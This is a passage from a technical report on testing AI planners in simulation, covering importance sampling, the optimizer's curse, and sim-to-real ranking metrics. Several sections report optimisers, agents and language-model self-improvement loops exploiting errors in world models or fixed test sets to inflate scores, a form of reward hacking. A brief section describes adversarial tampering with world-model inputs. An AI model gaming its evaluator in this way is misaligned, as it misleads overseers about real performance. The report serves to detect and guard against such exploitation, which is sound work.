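R_E is a fixed bonus, and d is the miss distance, included so that the program can learn from near misses. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so likelier failures earn more reward than similar but less likely ones. On the small board, a stumble has a probability of 10% and lowers the reward by 2.3, while a turn without one lowers it by only 0.1. The program will therefore choose a failure that needs one stumble over a similar one that needs two.

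Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters and found a near-collision in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first warning. These cases were useful to the developers, but the 18% is the share of starting positions from which the search found some route to a near-collision, however unlikely, and not the rate at which encounters end in one. In nearly six million simulated encounters without a search, a different prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000.

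A test of commercial self-driving truck software shows the difference more directly. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a car cuts in front of the truck and noise is added to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with randomly drawn noise, so by the rule of three its failure rate under that noise model is probably below 0.15%. When a trained stress-testing program chose the noise, the same truck software crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs. That figure measures how good the stress-testing program had become at causing crashes.

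The program also tended to find the same pattern of failure repeatedly. Warner and colleagues tried another method, which generates noise sequences, keeps the most dangerous 30%, trains a generator on those and repeats. It caused crashes in only about 3% of runs, but the crashes were more varied and the noise that caused them was much less improbable. In four of its nine crashes, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car. The researchers classed the other five as planner failures.

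### Estimating how often rare failures happen

*Importance sampling* also makes failures more common during the test, but corrects for it afterwards. Testers draw conditions x from a distribution q that favours danger instead of the normal distribution p, and estimate the failure rate as

(1/N) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

Suppose a plan fails only when a radio breaks, and then only half the time. If a radio breaks in one operation in 1,000, the plan's true failure rate is 0.05%. A tester who runs 1,000 ordinary rollouts has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures.

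If the tester deliberately breaks the radio in half the runs and leaves it to chance in the other half, about 500 of 1,000 runs will have a broken radio, and about 250 of those will fail. The raw failure rate is 25%. But a broken radio is about 500 times as common as normal here, so each of these failures gets a weight of about 0.002. Dividing the weighted total of 0.5 by 1,000 runs gives 0.05%, the correct failure rate. The standard error is under 0.003 percentage points. It would take about 670,000 ordinary rollouts to match that precision.

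The half of the runs left to chance protects against a wrong guess about what makes the plan fail. If the plan can also fail with a working radio, each such failure gets a weight of 2, so a single one raises the estimate from 0.05% to 0.25%. A tester who broke the radio in every run would never see these failures and would report too low a rate. Statisticians call this mix of targeted and ordinary sampling a *defensive mixture*. If a share α of the runs is targeted, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α).

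Binomial intervals don't apply to weighted results, because each run now contributes a weight instead of a simple 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that does. With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure rate is no higher than

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where Z̄ is the weighted estimate and V is the variance of the weighted results. The guarantee needs many runs. In the radio example, with β at 5%, the limit after 1,000 runs is about 1.8%, far above the estimate of 0.05%, because of the last term. After a million runs it would be about 0.052%.

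Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In a car-following test with a true failure rate of about 0.85%, their limit approached the true rate much faster than a binomial limit from ordinary runs. In the second test, a drone had to stay within a range of heights, and the gain was small. After a million runs, the limits were 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without, against a true rate of about 1.37%. Their map of dangerous conditions had missed some of the drone's failures, which reduces the benefit of targeting those conditions.

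The result also depends on p. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a companion article to the paper, lists a realistic simulator and an appropriate distribution of normal conditions among the assumptions behind the guarantee. If a defender can jam the radio at will, the failure has no fixed frequency, and the estimated failure rate would be 0.05% for a plan that actually fails half the time.

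## What happens when plans are optimised against the simulator

A plan's failure rate is a fair measure only if the planner didn't use the same test to write the plan. An AI planner can submit a plan, read the score, change the plan and try again thousands of times. Even IFPV selects once, by ranking its candidate plans on their simulated results. Many of the weaknesses that selection removes are real. But every simulator misjudges some plans, and a planner that keeps whatever scores well will also keep those the simulator overrates.

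A plan's simulated success rate has three parts:

score(p) = V(p) + m(p) + ε(p).

V(p) is how often plan p would succeed in reality, m(p) is the simulator's error about that plan, including any error in the opponent model, and ε(p) is luck in the rollouts. Choosing the plan with the highest score favours a high V, but also a high m and a high ε.

### Picking the luckiest plan

Suppose testers run 16 plans 75 times each in a perfect simulator, and every plan has a true success rate of 60%. Each measured success rate has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. The highest of the 16 is on average 1.77 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring plan will appear to succeed about 70% of the time. With 100 equally good plans, it would appear to succeed about 74% of the time.

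Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate appears to be worth 0.85 on average. The effect is weaker when the true values are further apart, which remained true after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their published figures.

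To compensate, Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which here pull each estimate towards the average. If the plans' true success rates varied around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best guess for a plan that scored 70% would be about 64%.

Testers can also rerun the winning plan with fresh random seeds. Reusing the old seeds lets the bias build up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found this in a different setting, where language models rewrote their own instructions and kept any version that scored better on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on unseen questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions the loop had never used removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were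 still off by about 6 points.

### Errors that fresh seeds don't remove

More rollouts reduce ε but leave m unchanged. Suppose 100 plans would each succeed 60% of the time in reality, and the simulator's errors about them have a standard deviation of 10 points. Even with unlimited rollouts, the top-scoring plan will score about 85%, and it will score the same when testers rerun it.

*Model exploitation* means finding plans that score well because the model is wrong about them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a case in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in a way that put out incoming fireballs, which is impossible in the real game.

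*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a reversed ranking. With J_T(π) for the value of policy π in reality and J_T′(π) for its value in the model, the model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

The paper proves that if the planner can vary its policies continuously, any model that ranks them differently from reality must reverse the true order of at least one pair, unless it gives every policy the same value. The proof doesn't cover a short list of fixed plans, which may contain no reversed pair.

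### Longer searches, worse plans

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how exploitation develops during a search. In their Wall task, an agent must get from one room to another through a door. Each plan has five blocks of five actions, and a world model called DINO-WM predicts the result of each block. As in IFPV, the agent carries out the plan as written.

The planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, which starts with random plans and improves them over 30 iterations. In each iteration, it generates 300 plans, uses the world model to predict where they end, and keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal. The next 300 plans are variations on those 30.

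Tian and colleagues ran the search on 148 problems. After every iteration, they executed the current plan in the program that defines the task, which stands in for reality. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the 30 iterations of the standard search.

They also compared the predicted and true costs of 50 candidate plans from a single iteration. At iteration 10, about 85% of a predicted difference between two plans appeared in their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, so the planner was choosing mainly based on the model's errors.

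Executing the plan after every iteration also shows which problems the planner solves and then loses. Tian and colleagues call the share it loses the *adversarial rate*:

adversarial rate = (problems solved at some iteration but failed by the final plan) / (problems solved at some iteration).

On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems at some point, but its final plan failed 64 of them (52%). This failure rate ranged from 14% to 68% in seven of the thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Those seven included all three world models and both search methods. In the other six, the rate was at most 8%, and in two of those it was zero, so exploitation is common in these systems but not inevitable.

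Tian and colleagues found that the model's own predictions were little help in telling failing plans from successful ones. They rated various measures on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Measures of how unusual the predicted future looked scored at most 0.63. The search had selected plans whose predicted futures looked successful, so the failing plans had convincing predictions too.

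### Reading the actions back

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the *round-trip check*, compares each plan with its own predicted future. A small second network looks at two consecutive predicted states and estimates what actions would have led from one to the other. If its estimate doesn't match the planned actions, the plan receives a penalty:

new cost(a) = ĉ(a) + λ · (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − s(aₜ)‖².

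Here ĉ(a) is the predicted cost of plan a, H is the number of blocks, ẑₜ is the predicted state before block t, g is the second network, s(aₜ) is the sum of the five actions in the block, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

The check uses the sum because two states don't reveal the order of the actions between them. On the small board, "up, down, up" and "up, up, down" both move the runner one square up. In another navigation task, TwoRoom, the network estimated the sum almost perfectly, but its estimates of individual actions were no better than guessing their average.

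The table gives the percentage of problems that the final plan solved with the check and with several alternatives:

| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 39 | 64 | 77 |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52 | 61 | 70 |
| Search stopped early | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| Penalty when five models disagree | 61 | not reported | not reported |
| Round-trip check | 76 | 79 | 81 |
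| World model retrained on corrected data | 82 | not reported | not reported |

The last row reflects an error that Tian and colleagues found in Wall's training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, so the model learned to underestimate the agent's movement. The planner exploited this with actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal because that data contained the same mistake.

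The round-trip check made up most of the difference without anyone correcting the data, and added at most 3.1% to planning time. But when the search on Wall ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%, which suggests that a long enough search can find plans that pass the check and still fail. The check also brought no significant gain to planners that already had a low adversarial rate, and success for one of them fell from 67% to 52%.

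Replanning hid much of the problem on Wall. When the agent could make a second plan after the first, and each search stopped after 10 iterations, success was 88% without the check and 89% with it. IFPV does not make a second plan.

### Why planning leaves the training data

World models usually learn from recordings, and a planner asks them about actions that may appear in no recording. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, set out the mismatch. Training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise

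E[‖f_θ(z, a) − z′‖²],

the average error in predicting the next state z′ from state z and action a, over the recorded data. Planning then keeps θ fixed and chooses the actions to minimise

‖ẑ_final(a₁, …, a_H) − z_goal‖²,

the distance between the predicted final state and the goal. Nothing in the second formula keeps the actions close to the recorded ones. The search can therefore move into states where the model had little or no data, and each prediction there becomes the input to the next, so errors accumulate.

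On a block-pushing task, Parthasarathy and colleagues found that DINO-WM's predictions were less accurate for the planner's action sequences than for expert ones. They then ran the planner's actions in the true simulator, added the resulting states to the training data and retrained the model. After retraining, its predictions were more accurate for the planner's sequences than for the expert ones.

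With the cross-entropy method and no replanning, retraining the model raised the success rate from 78% to 90% on block-pushing but lowered it from 90% to 62% in a maze. With replanning, the retrained model did at least as well as the original on all three tasks.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives an example of what missing data can do. Singh trained walking policies inside learned simulators of a four-legged robot, then tested them in a separate physics simulator. Policies from three simulators that Singh rebuilt had higher expected rewards than one from the original developers' simulator, but they fell in every test episode, while the policy from the original simulator fell in 10%.

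The failed policies' imagined movements were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' own walking policy. The training data contained 10,000 moments of walking and no falls, so the rebuilt simulators almost never predicted a fall. A learned opponent could have a similar gap if its training data contained few successful defences against a certain kind of plan. A planner would then favour that kind of plan because the opponent had never learned to stop it.

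### Deliberate tampering

Someone who wants a bad plan to pass could also deliberately cause errors in a world model. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) shows that small changes to a model's input images can alter where it places the agent or how it predicts the effects of actions. Either error could mislead planners that rely on the model.

The first kind also misled the evaluation of policies. In three simulated control tasks, actions suited to a different situation outscored the appropriate ones in 63% to 90% of cases. After the researchers trained the image-processing part of the model to resist such changes, the range fell to 7% to 15%. Their attempts to corrupt the training of new policies were inconclusive, and the attacks assumed full access to the model's parameters. These results are a reason to control who can alter the model and its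 inputs in a plan test, as well as who can alter the plan.

### From the environment to the opponent

Tian and colleagues, Parthasarathy and colleagues, and Singh all measured what happens when a planner exploits a model of its surroundings, but none of their tasks has an opponent. There is reason to expect the same with a learned opponent, because as long as the opponent's rule stays fixed during the search, the planner cannot distinguish the opponent from the surroundings. The search selects plans only by their scores, and an error in the opponent's moves can raise a score just as an error in the simulator's rules can.

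The size of the effect is much less certain. Opponents may be harder to model than physics, which would leave more errors to exploit. But IFPV's planner uses language models to write plans and compares only a small number of them. This is a far weaker search than generating 300 candidates 30 times, so the planner may never find the simulated opponent's strangest mistakes.

The closest experiment to a plan test is in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026), which trained a policy inside a learned model of a video game between two teams of five heroes, then tested it in the real game. In the early runs, the policy repeatedly reached about 30 wins in 60 games, then dropped to 8 or fewer within four to six updates. No measurement inside the learned model tracked the collapse. In the real game, kills and deaths fell along with wins, because the policy was learning to avoid fighting.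 But the opponent's decision rule was an exact copy of the real one, so the policy exploited errors in the model of the game rather than in the model of the opponent's choices.

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a 2007 poker study by Johanson and colleagues, who built strategies to beat a model of one particular opponent. The strategies did very well against that opponent but poorly against others. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) adds that if the model is only slightly wrong, a best response to it does only slightly worse than expected. A plan optimised against a simulated opponent is therefore most at risk when the real opponent behaves very differently from the model.

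In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), optimising against learned opponents did little harm. An agent learned to model its opponents from 100 episodes in which it acted at random, then optimised its actions against those models. Its predicted payoff was about 1.0 above its real payoff, but the gap didn't grow. The random episodes covered opponents' responses to a wide range of actions, which records of real operations rarely do.

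Tests of driving planners suggest that a planner can also benefit from sharing assumptions with the simulated traffic. In the nuPlan benchmark, the standard traffic follows a simple rule called IDM, and one of the planners uses the same rule. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the traffic with learned drivers, that planner's score fell from 72.42 to 70.75 on one set of scenes and from 62.26 to 57.49 on another. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) summarises a similar study by Hagedorn and colleagues, which found that IDM traffic made planners look better than they were and that changing the traffic changed their ranking. These planners weren't necessarily optimised against IDM traffic, so the results show only that scores depend on the simulated traffic.

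### Withheld opponents

The most direct safeguard is to keep some opponents and simulators away from the planner until the final test. Kieto held out random seeds in a similar way. The policy that looked best before the main training loop won 45% of its games on the seeds used to monitor progress, but only 34% on seeds that had not been used in any decision.

Testing a plan with fresh seeds would show whether it succeeded by luck, but testing whether it exploits a flaw in the opponent model requires an opponent without that flaw. Two opponents trained on the same ACTS records might both fail to account for the same manoeuvre. A better withheld set would include opponents built in different ways, such as a script written by someone who hasn't seen the plans, a model trained on other data, and an adversary trained from scratch against the final plan, as in the Go research.

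A withheld opponent also loses its value with use. If the planner's developers revise a plan after seeing it fail against that opponent and then test it again, they have started to optimise against that opponent too. They can still learn from the failure, but the next final test needs a new opponent.

### Pools of opponents

Training against many opponents reduces the reward for exploiting any one opponent's mistakes. If a trick raises a plan's success rate from 50% to 100% against one opponent in a pool of ten and does nothing against the rest, the average rises by only 5 percentage points. *AlphaExploitem* trained its poker player against strong rivals, deliberately flawed players and earlier versions of itself. A pool doesn't help with errors that all its members share, or with errors in the simulator itself.

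Another option is to trust the opponent model only partly. A *restricted Nash response*, as *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays a best response. In a simplified version, a plan's score is

p · (success against the model) + (1 − p) · (success against the best response).

Plan A from the earlier example succeeded 85.6% of the time against the sampling opponent and 10% of the time against the best response, while plan B succeeded 64.9% and 60% of the time. If the first result is weighted by p and the second by 1 − p, plan A scores higher only when p is above about 71%. Planners therefore have to state how much they trust the model, although they may have little evidence for choosing p.

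### Retraining the opponent

Retraining the model on the planner's attempts reduces the errors that the planner exploits. Before retraining, Kieto's model predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as occurred in the policy's real games; afterwards, it predicted 1.16 times as many. In a controlled comparison, policies trained in the updated model won 58.2% of their games from one side of the map, compared with 49.0% for policies trained in the original. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator against a second program that searches for policies whose predicted value is furthest from their real value.

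Both methods need data from the real environment, and Kieto's project played about 46,000 real games. Military planners can't do anything comparable. They could run new plans in ACTS and retrain the opponent on the results, but it would learn only how the simulated defenders respond, and real defenders may respond differently.

Retraining a simulator can also make it less useful. Singh fine-tuned copies of the original robot simulator on new physics data. All 18 copies that Singh tested became more accurate over short periods, but 13 no longer produced policies that could walk.

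### Limits on the search

A planner can also search less. Stopping early helped on Wall, but Tian and colleagues had to execute plans on separate problems to learn when to stop. Kieto instead penalised the policy for moving away from the version that had done best in real games. After Kieto added this penalty and stopped penalising deaths, training no longer collapsed, and the final policy won 70% of its games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, though the opponent also won none from that side when it played itself.

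Shorter plans leave less room for errors to build up. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a policy's expected total reward in the model differs from its real value by at most H²δ. Here δ is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, and H is roughly the number of steps that count. The limit is 100δ for 10 steps and 10,000δ for 100. This is a worst-case limit, and actual reversals in how two policies rank may be much smaller.

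*Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards when swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests this was likely due to short predictions and replanning at every step. IFPV's plans lack both protections because they run for up to 200 steps without replanning.

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing learned simulators under optimisation, because checks on recorded data can miss errors that a planner will find. Before relying on an opponent model, testers could let a planner search against it for much longer than usual, then run the resulting plans against withheld opponents. If the plans' scores against the model keep rising while their success against the withheld opponents falls, the testers have found roughly how much search they can run before the model's scores become misleading.

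## How well simulated results match real ones

Testing a plan against withheld opponents can reveal that it exploits one simulator's mistakes, but those tests also run in simulation. Measuring how well simulated results hold in reality requires running the same candidate plans in both and comparing the results. The comparison shows whether the simulator estimates success rates accurately and whether it ranks the plans correctly. A commander needs accurate rates to decide whether to attempt an operation at all. For a planner choosing between several plans, a correct ranking is enough, and a simulator can produce one even when its success rates are badly wrong.

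Huang and colleagues compared IFPV's ranking with experts' opinions but not with real outcomes. Comparing simulated and real results for the same task is easier in robotics, because a robot can attempt that task many times.

### Measures of agreement

Let sᵢ be the real success rate of candidate i, ŝᵢ its simulated rate, and n the number of candidates. The mean absolute error, (1/n) Σᵢ |ŝᵢ − sᵢ|, measures how accurate the rates are. The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the real and simulated rates follow a straight line:

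r = Σᵢ (sᵢ − μ)(ŝᵢ − μ̂) / √[Σᵢ (sᵢ − μ)² · Σᵢ (ŝᵢ − μ̂)²],

where μ and μ̂ are the average real and simulated rates. It reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, even if the simulated rates are wrong. If three policies succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time in reality but 20%, 30% and 40% in simulation, r is 1 and the mean error is 30 percentage points.

*Rank correlation* ignores the rates and compares only the order. Spearman's version applies the formula above to the candidates' ranks. Kendall's version counts pairs:

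τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs that the simulator puts in the right order and D the number it reverses, leaving ties aside.

Neither version allows for how much a reversal costs. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) does:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ,

where vᵢⱼ is the real difference |sᵢ − sⱼ| if the simulator gets the order of i and j wrong, and 0 otherwise. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 20%, 50%, 78% and 80%, and the simulator swaps the last two. Pearson's correlation is 0.998 and Spearman's is 0.8. MMRV is only 0.01, because someone who picks the wrong one of the top two loses just 2 points.

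### Robots in a generated world

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team turned the video generator Veo into a simulator for a two-armed robot. Given the robot's next intended poses and images from its four cameras, Veo generates what the cameras would see. The policy uses those images to choose the robot's next movements, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and mark it as a success or a failure.

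The team compared eight versions of one robot policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, such as putting grapes in a particular compartment of a box. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. Its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low. A developer could have used the simulator to choose the best version, though not to predict how often that version would succeed.

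To test unfamiliar conditions, the researchers had an image editor alter the starting picture and then built the altered scene on a real table. They added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an object the policy had never trained on. For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, the simulator predicted the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more, and the new object most. Real trials largely matched this ranking, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, although a correlation based on so few conditions is weak evidence by itself. The predicted rates were again too low.

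The simulator also predicted how five of the policy versions would compare when the researchers added a cloth or a toy. With new objects, all five did badly, so their order was harder to predict. In the videos, many of the best policy's failures seemed to happen because it reached for a more familiar object. For instance, when the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana.

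Researchers can use the same method to look for dangerous behaviour without putting anyone at risk. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. When the team rebuilt both scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. Two examples are too few to estimate how many of the simulator's warnings would be false alarms, or how many real hazards it would miss.

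Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found closer agreement in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They took six policies from a public leaderboard, each with results from the same 90 real sessions, and used their world model, HF-WM, to generate a video of every session. The language model GPT-5 judged whether each video showed a success. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and an average error of 2.4 percentage points, so HF-WM predicted both the policies' success rates and their ranking well.

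HF-WM's MMRV of 0.002 comes from one tie, in which two policies had the same simulated success rate although one had succeeded in one more real session. One session in 90 is a difference of about 0.011, which is 0.002 when averaged over the six policies.

With only six policies, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.85 to 0.998. The test also seems to have been easier than the one with Veo. HF-WM received the starting image and the actions each policy had produced, apparently in the real session. The policy therefore didn't have to react to generated images, and its actions may already have revealed much about the result. For example, if the gripper closed beside the cup in reality, the same actions will make it close beside the cup in the video.

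### Reversed rankings and easy worlds

In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) report a case where the order came out wrong. They ran three robot policies inside five video world models on 17 tasks from the WorldGym benchmark and compared the results with published success rates for real robots. When the models refined each prediction in ten steps, the correlations across all policies and tasks were between 0.49 and 0.62.

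Generating with two steps instead of ten takes less compute, but the correlation for three of the models fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. All three ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The other two models, whose training had made changes over time easier to predict, ranked the two policies correctly, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.67.

In the three models that failed, the correlations within each policy hardly changed. Their results still separated easy tasks from hard ones for a given policy, but reversed the comparison between policies. A tester who checked only task difficulty would have missed this. Anyone who validates a simulator at full quality and then runs thousands of rollouts at a lower-quality setting risks the same error.

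Some errors come from the program that judges the results. Scardecchia and Yang used the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as their judge and checked it on 48 real episodes that people had labelled. It classified all 24 successes correctly but also marked 6 of the 24 failures as successes. At that error rate, a policy with a true success rate of 20% appears to succeed 40% of the time, and one with a true rate of 80% appears to succeed 85% of the time. The better policy still scores higher, but the measured gap between the two shrinks from 60 percentage points to 45.

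World models can also make a task too easy. In *Persistent Robot World Models*, Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) tested three policies on three tasks, with 5 real and 11 simulated runs per policy and task, and scored how far each run progressed. Policies tended to get further in both world models than on the real robot. The newer model, which had trained on its own multi-step predictions, had a slightly higher correlation with the real results than the older one (0.822 against 0.796) and a lower MMRV (0.006 against 0.053). Five real runs per policy and task are too few to draw firm conclusions from these differences.

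A likely reason for such overestimates is that robot recordings mostly show successes. Tu and colleagues found that existing world models followed the robot's actions less accurately in failed runs, and suggest the models tend to drift towards outcomes that look successful. To counter this, they trained HF-WM partly on deliberately altered actions. But Veo's success rates were too low, so testers can't apply the same correction to every world model. They need real trials to find out whether their own simulator overestimates or underestimates success.

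How realistic a simulation looks is an unreliable guide to its accuracy. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed world models that more than 100 teams had entered in a competition. Annotators scored whether each simulated episode ended the same way as the matching real one. This is a stricter test than comparing success rates, because simulated and real runs can both succeed half the time and still have different outcomes in every matched pair.

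Some visual measures tracked the annotators' scores. How consistently the model drew the main objects had a correlation of 0.88 with those scores, but background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background and does not reflect the robot's actions. Small errors also built up over longer runs, and some models that produced convincing short clips deteriorated badly within 40 seconds.

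Some impressive figures compare one simulator with another rather than with real results. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 between success rates in its world model and in LIBERO, a physics simulator. This suggests that PrimeSim can stand in for LIBERO, but PrimeSim may also reproduce LIBERO's errors in simulating real robots. IFPV's prediction errors have the same limitation, since they measure agreement with ACTS.

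### Why shared errors cancel

A simulator can be wrong about every candidate and still rank them correctly if it is equally wrong about all of them. As before, let V(p) be the real success rate of plan p and m(p) the simulator's error about it, and leave luck aside. The simulated gap between plans A and B is then

[V(A) + m(A)] − [V(B) + m(B)] = [V(A) − V(B)] + [m(A) − m(B)].

The error in the gap is m(A) − m(B), so whatever the two errors have in common disappears.

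Suppose a simulator exaggerates the danger of a mountain pass, which lowers the success rate of any plan that uses it by 20 percentage points. Plans A and B use the pass. Plan A would succeed 70% of the time in reality and 50% in simulation, and Plan B 60% and 40%, so the simulated gap between them is correct. Plan C avoids the pass and succeeds 55% of the time in both, so it ranks first in simulation even though it is the worst of the three in reality.

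Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, work out where these errors come from when a policy acts over many steps. Let V(s) be the total reward that the policy can expect from state s in reality, and V̂(s) the total in the world model. Each total is the immediate reward plus the expected total from the next state s′, multiplied by a number γ just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

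V(s) = r + γE[V(s′)],

V̂(s) = r̂ + γÊ[V̂(s′)].

E averages over the next states that occur in reality, and Ê over those that the model predicts. Subtracting the second line from the first, then adding and subtracting γE[V̂(s′)], gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = b(s) + γE[V(s′) − V̂(s′)],

b(s) = r − r̂ + γ(E[V̂(s′)] − Ê[V̂(s′)]).

Here b(s) is the error that the model introduces in a single step. The last term of the first equation is the same difference one step later, so the substitution can be repeated. The total error is therefore the sum of the one-step errors in the states that the policy visits in reality:

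J(π) − Ĵ(π) = Σₜ γᵗ E[b(sₜ)] = E_dπ[b_π] / (1 − γ).

J(π) and Ĵ(π) are policy π's average totals from its starting states, in reality and in the model. E_dπ is an average over states, weighted by how often π visits them, with later visits counting for less. Subtracting the same equation for another policy, μ, gives the *pairwise identity*:

[J(π) − J(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = (E_dπ[b_π] − E_dμ[b_μ]) / (1 − γ).

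The right-hand side is zero when the model's average one-step error is the same for both policies. This happens if the error is the same everywhere, or if the policies have the same errors in each state and visit the states equally often. Related policies are likely to behave alike, which also explains why Veo might rank versions of one policy well. The errors are less likely to cancel when the candidates take different routes, as plan C did, or when optimisation has steered one of them towards the model's mistakes.

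The identity also limits how much real performance is lost by choosing the candidate that scores highest in simulation. That candidate scores at least as well in simulation as the one that is really best, so its real score can't fall short of the best one's by more than the error in the simulated gap between them. In the example, choosing C over A loses 15 points, and the simulated gap between them is wrong by 20.

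### Forty-five policies and eight audits

Ariq and Ahmad tested these ideas on two tasks, a running robot and a walking robot. For each task, they trained 45 policies using three learning methods. They used a physics simulator in place of the real world, so the experiment measures how well a learned model matches the simulator, not a physical robot.

The learned model ranked the policies well. Kendall's correlation was 0.96 for running and 0.80 for walking, so the model reversed roughly 2% of the running pairs and 10% of the walking pairs. Its scores were less accurate. The best walking policy scored 171 in the physics simulator, while the highest score in the learned model was 137. For walking policies from the same training run, most of the error cancelled when two policies were compared. The error in the difference between their scores was 11% of their combined individual errors, compared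 with 67% for running.

Related policies were easier to compare in the walking task, where the model ranked 4.4% of pairs from the same training run in the wrong order, compared with 19.1% of pairs from runs with different random seeds. They were not easier to compare in the running task, where errors cancelled slightly less for policies from the same run than for less closely related ones.

The researchers also tried combining many simulated runs with a few real ones. Their method, RAVEL, runs two policies from the same starting conditions in both environments, which they call an *audit*, and corrects the simulated gap:

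corrected gap = simulated gap + average over audits of (real gap − simulated gap).

Suppose policy A leads by 10 points over many simulated runs. In the audits, its lead averages 9 points in simulation but 4 in reality. The corrected lead is 10 + (4 − 9) = 5 points. This correction is right on average no matter how bad the simulator is, but it may be imprecise when there are few audits.

Starting both policies from the same conditions in each audit should make the correction more precise if the model makes similar errors about both. It hardly helped here, because the correlation between two policies' errors in the same audit averaged 0.007 for running and 0.090 for walking. Even from identical starting points, different policies soon reach different states, where the model makes different errors. Shared errors cancelled in the long-run averages but helped little in individual trials.

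RAVEL eliminates a policy only when a confidence interval shows that another is better. The margin on each side of the corrected gap is

B · √(2 ln(2K(K − 1)N/δ) / n),

where K is the number of candidates, n the number of audits so far, N the maximum number of audits and δ the accepted chance of a mistake. B is the largest error that the simulated gap can have in any audit. With eight candidates, eight audits and δ at 5%, the margin is about 1.6B. That is wider than the limit B already guarantees, so a certificate based on this formula needs many more audits before the real data can tighten it.

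With eight audits, which used 64 episodes in the physics simulator, RAVEL certified 13.2% of decisions in the running task and none in the walking task. With two or four audits, it certified none in either task.

The method was more useful for making a best guess about which policy to choose. In the walking task, choosing by the learned model alone gave a normalised loss of 0.069 compared with the best policy. Four audits cut this loss to 0.019, while a method that used the same number of real episodes and no simulation had a loss of 0.028. With eight audits, the method without simulation did better, with a loss of 0.012 against 0.018. Simulation helped most when real trials were scarce. In the running task, the learned model alone was almost perfect, and correcting it with two audits made its choices slightly worse.

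### Accepting a simulation for a stated use

The Pentagon's instruction on modelling and simulation ties validation to a specific intended use rather than to accuracy in general. It also requires *accreditation*, an official decision that the simulation is acceptable for that use. The trials with Veo would support using it to choose between versions of one policy for short tasks on a table, but not relying on its success rates or using it for tasks that last several minutes.

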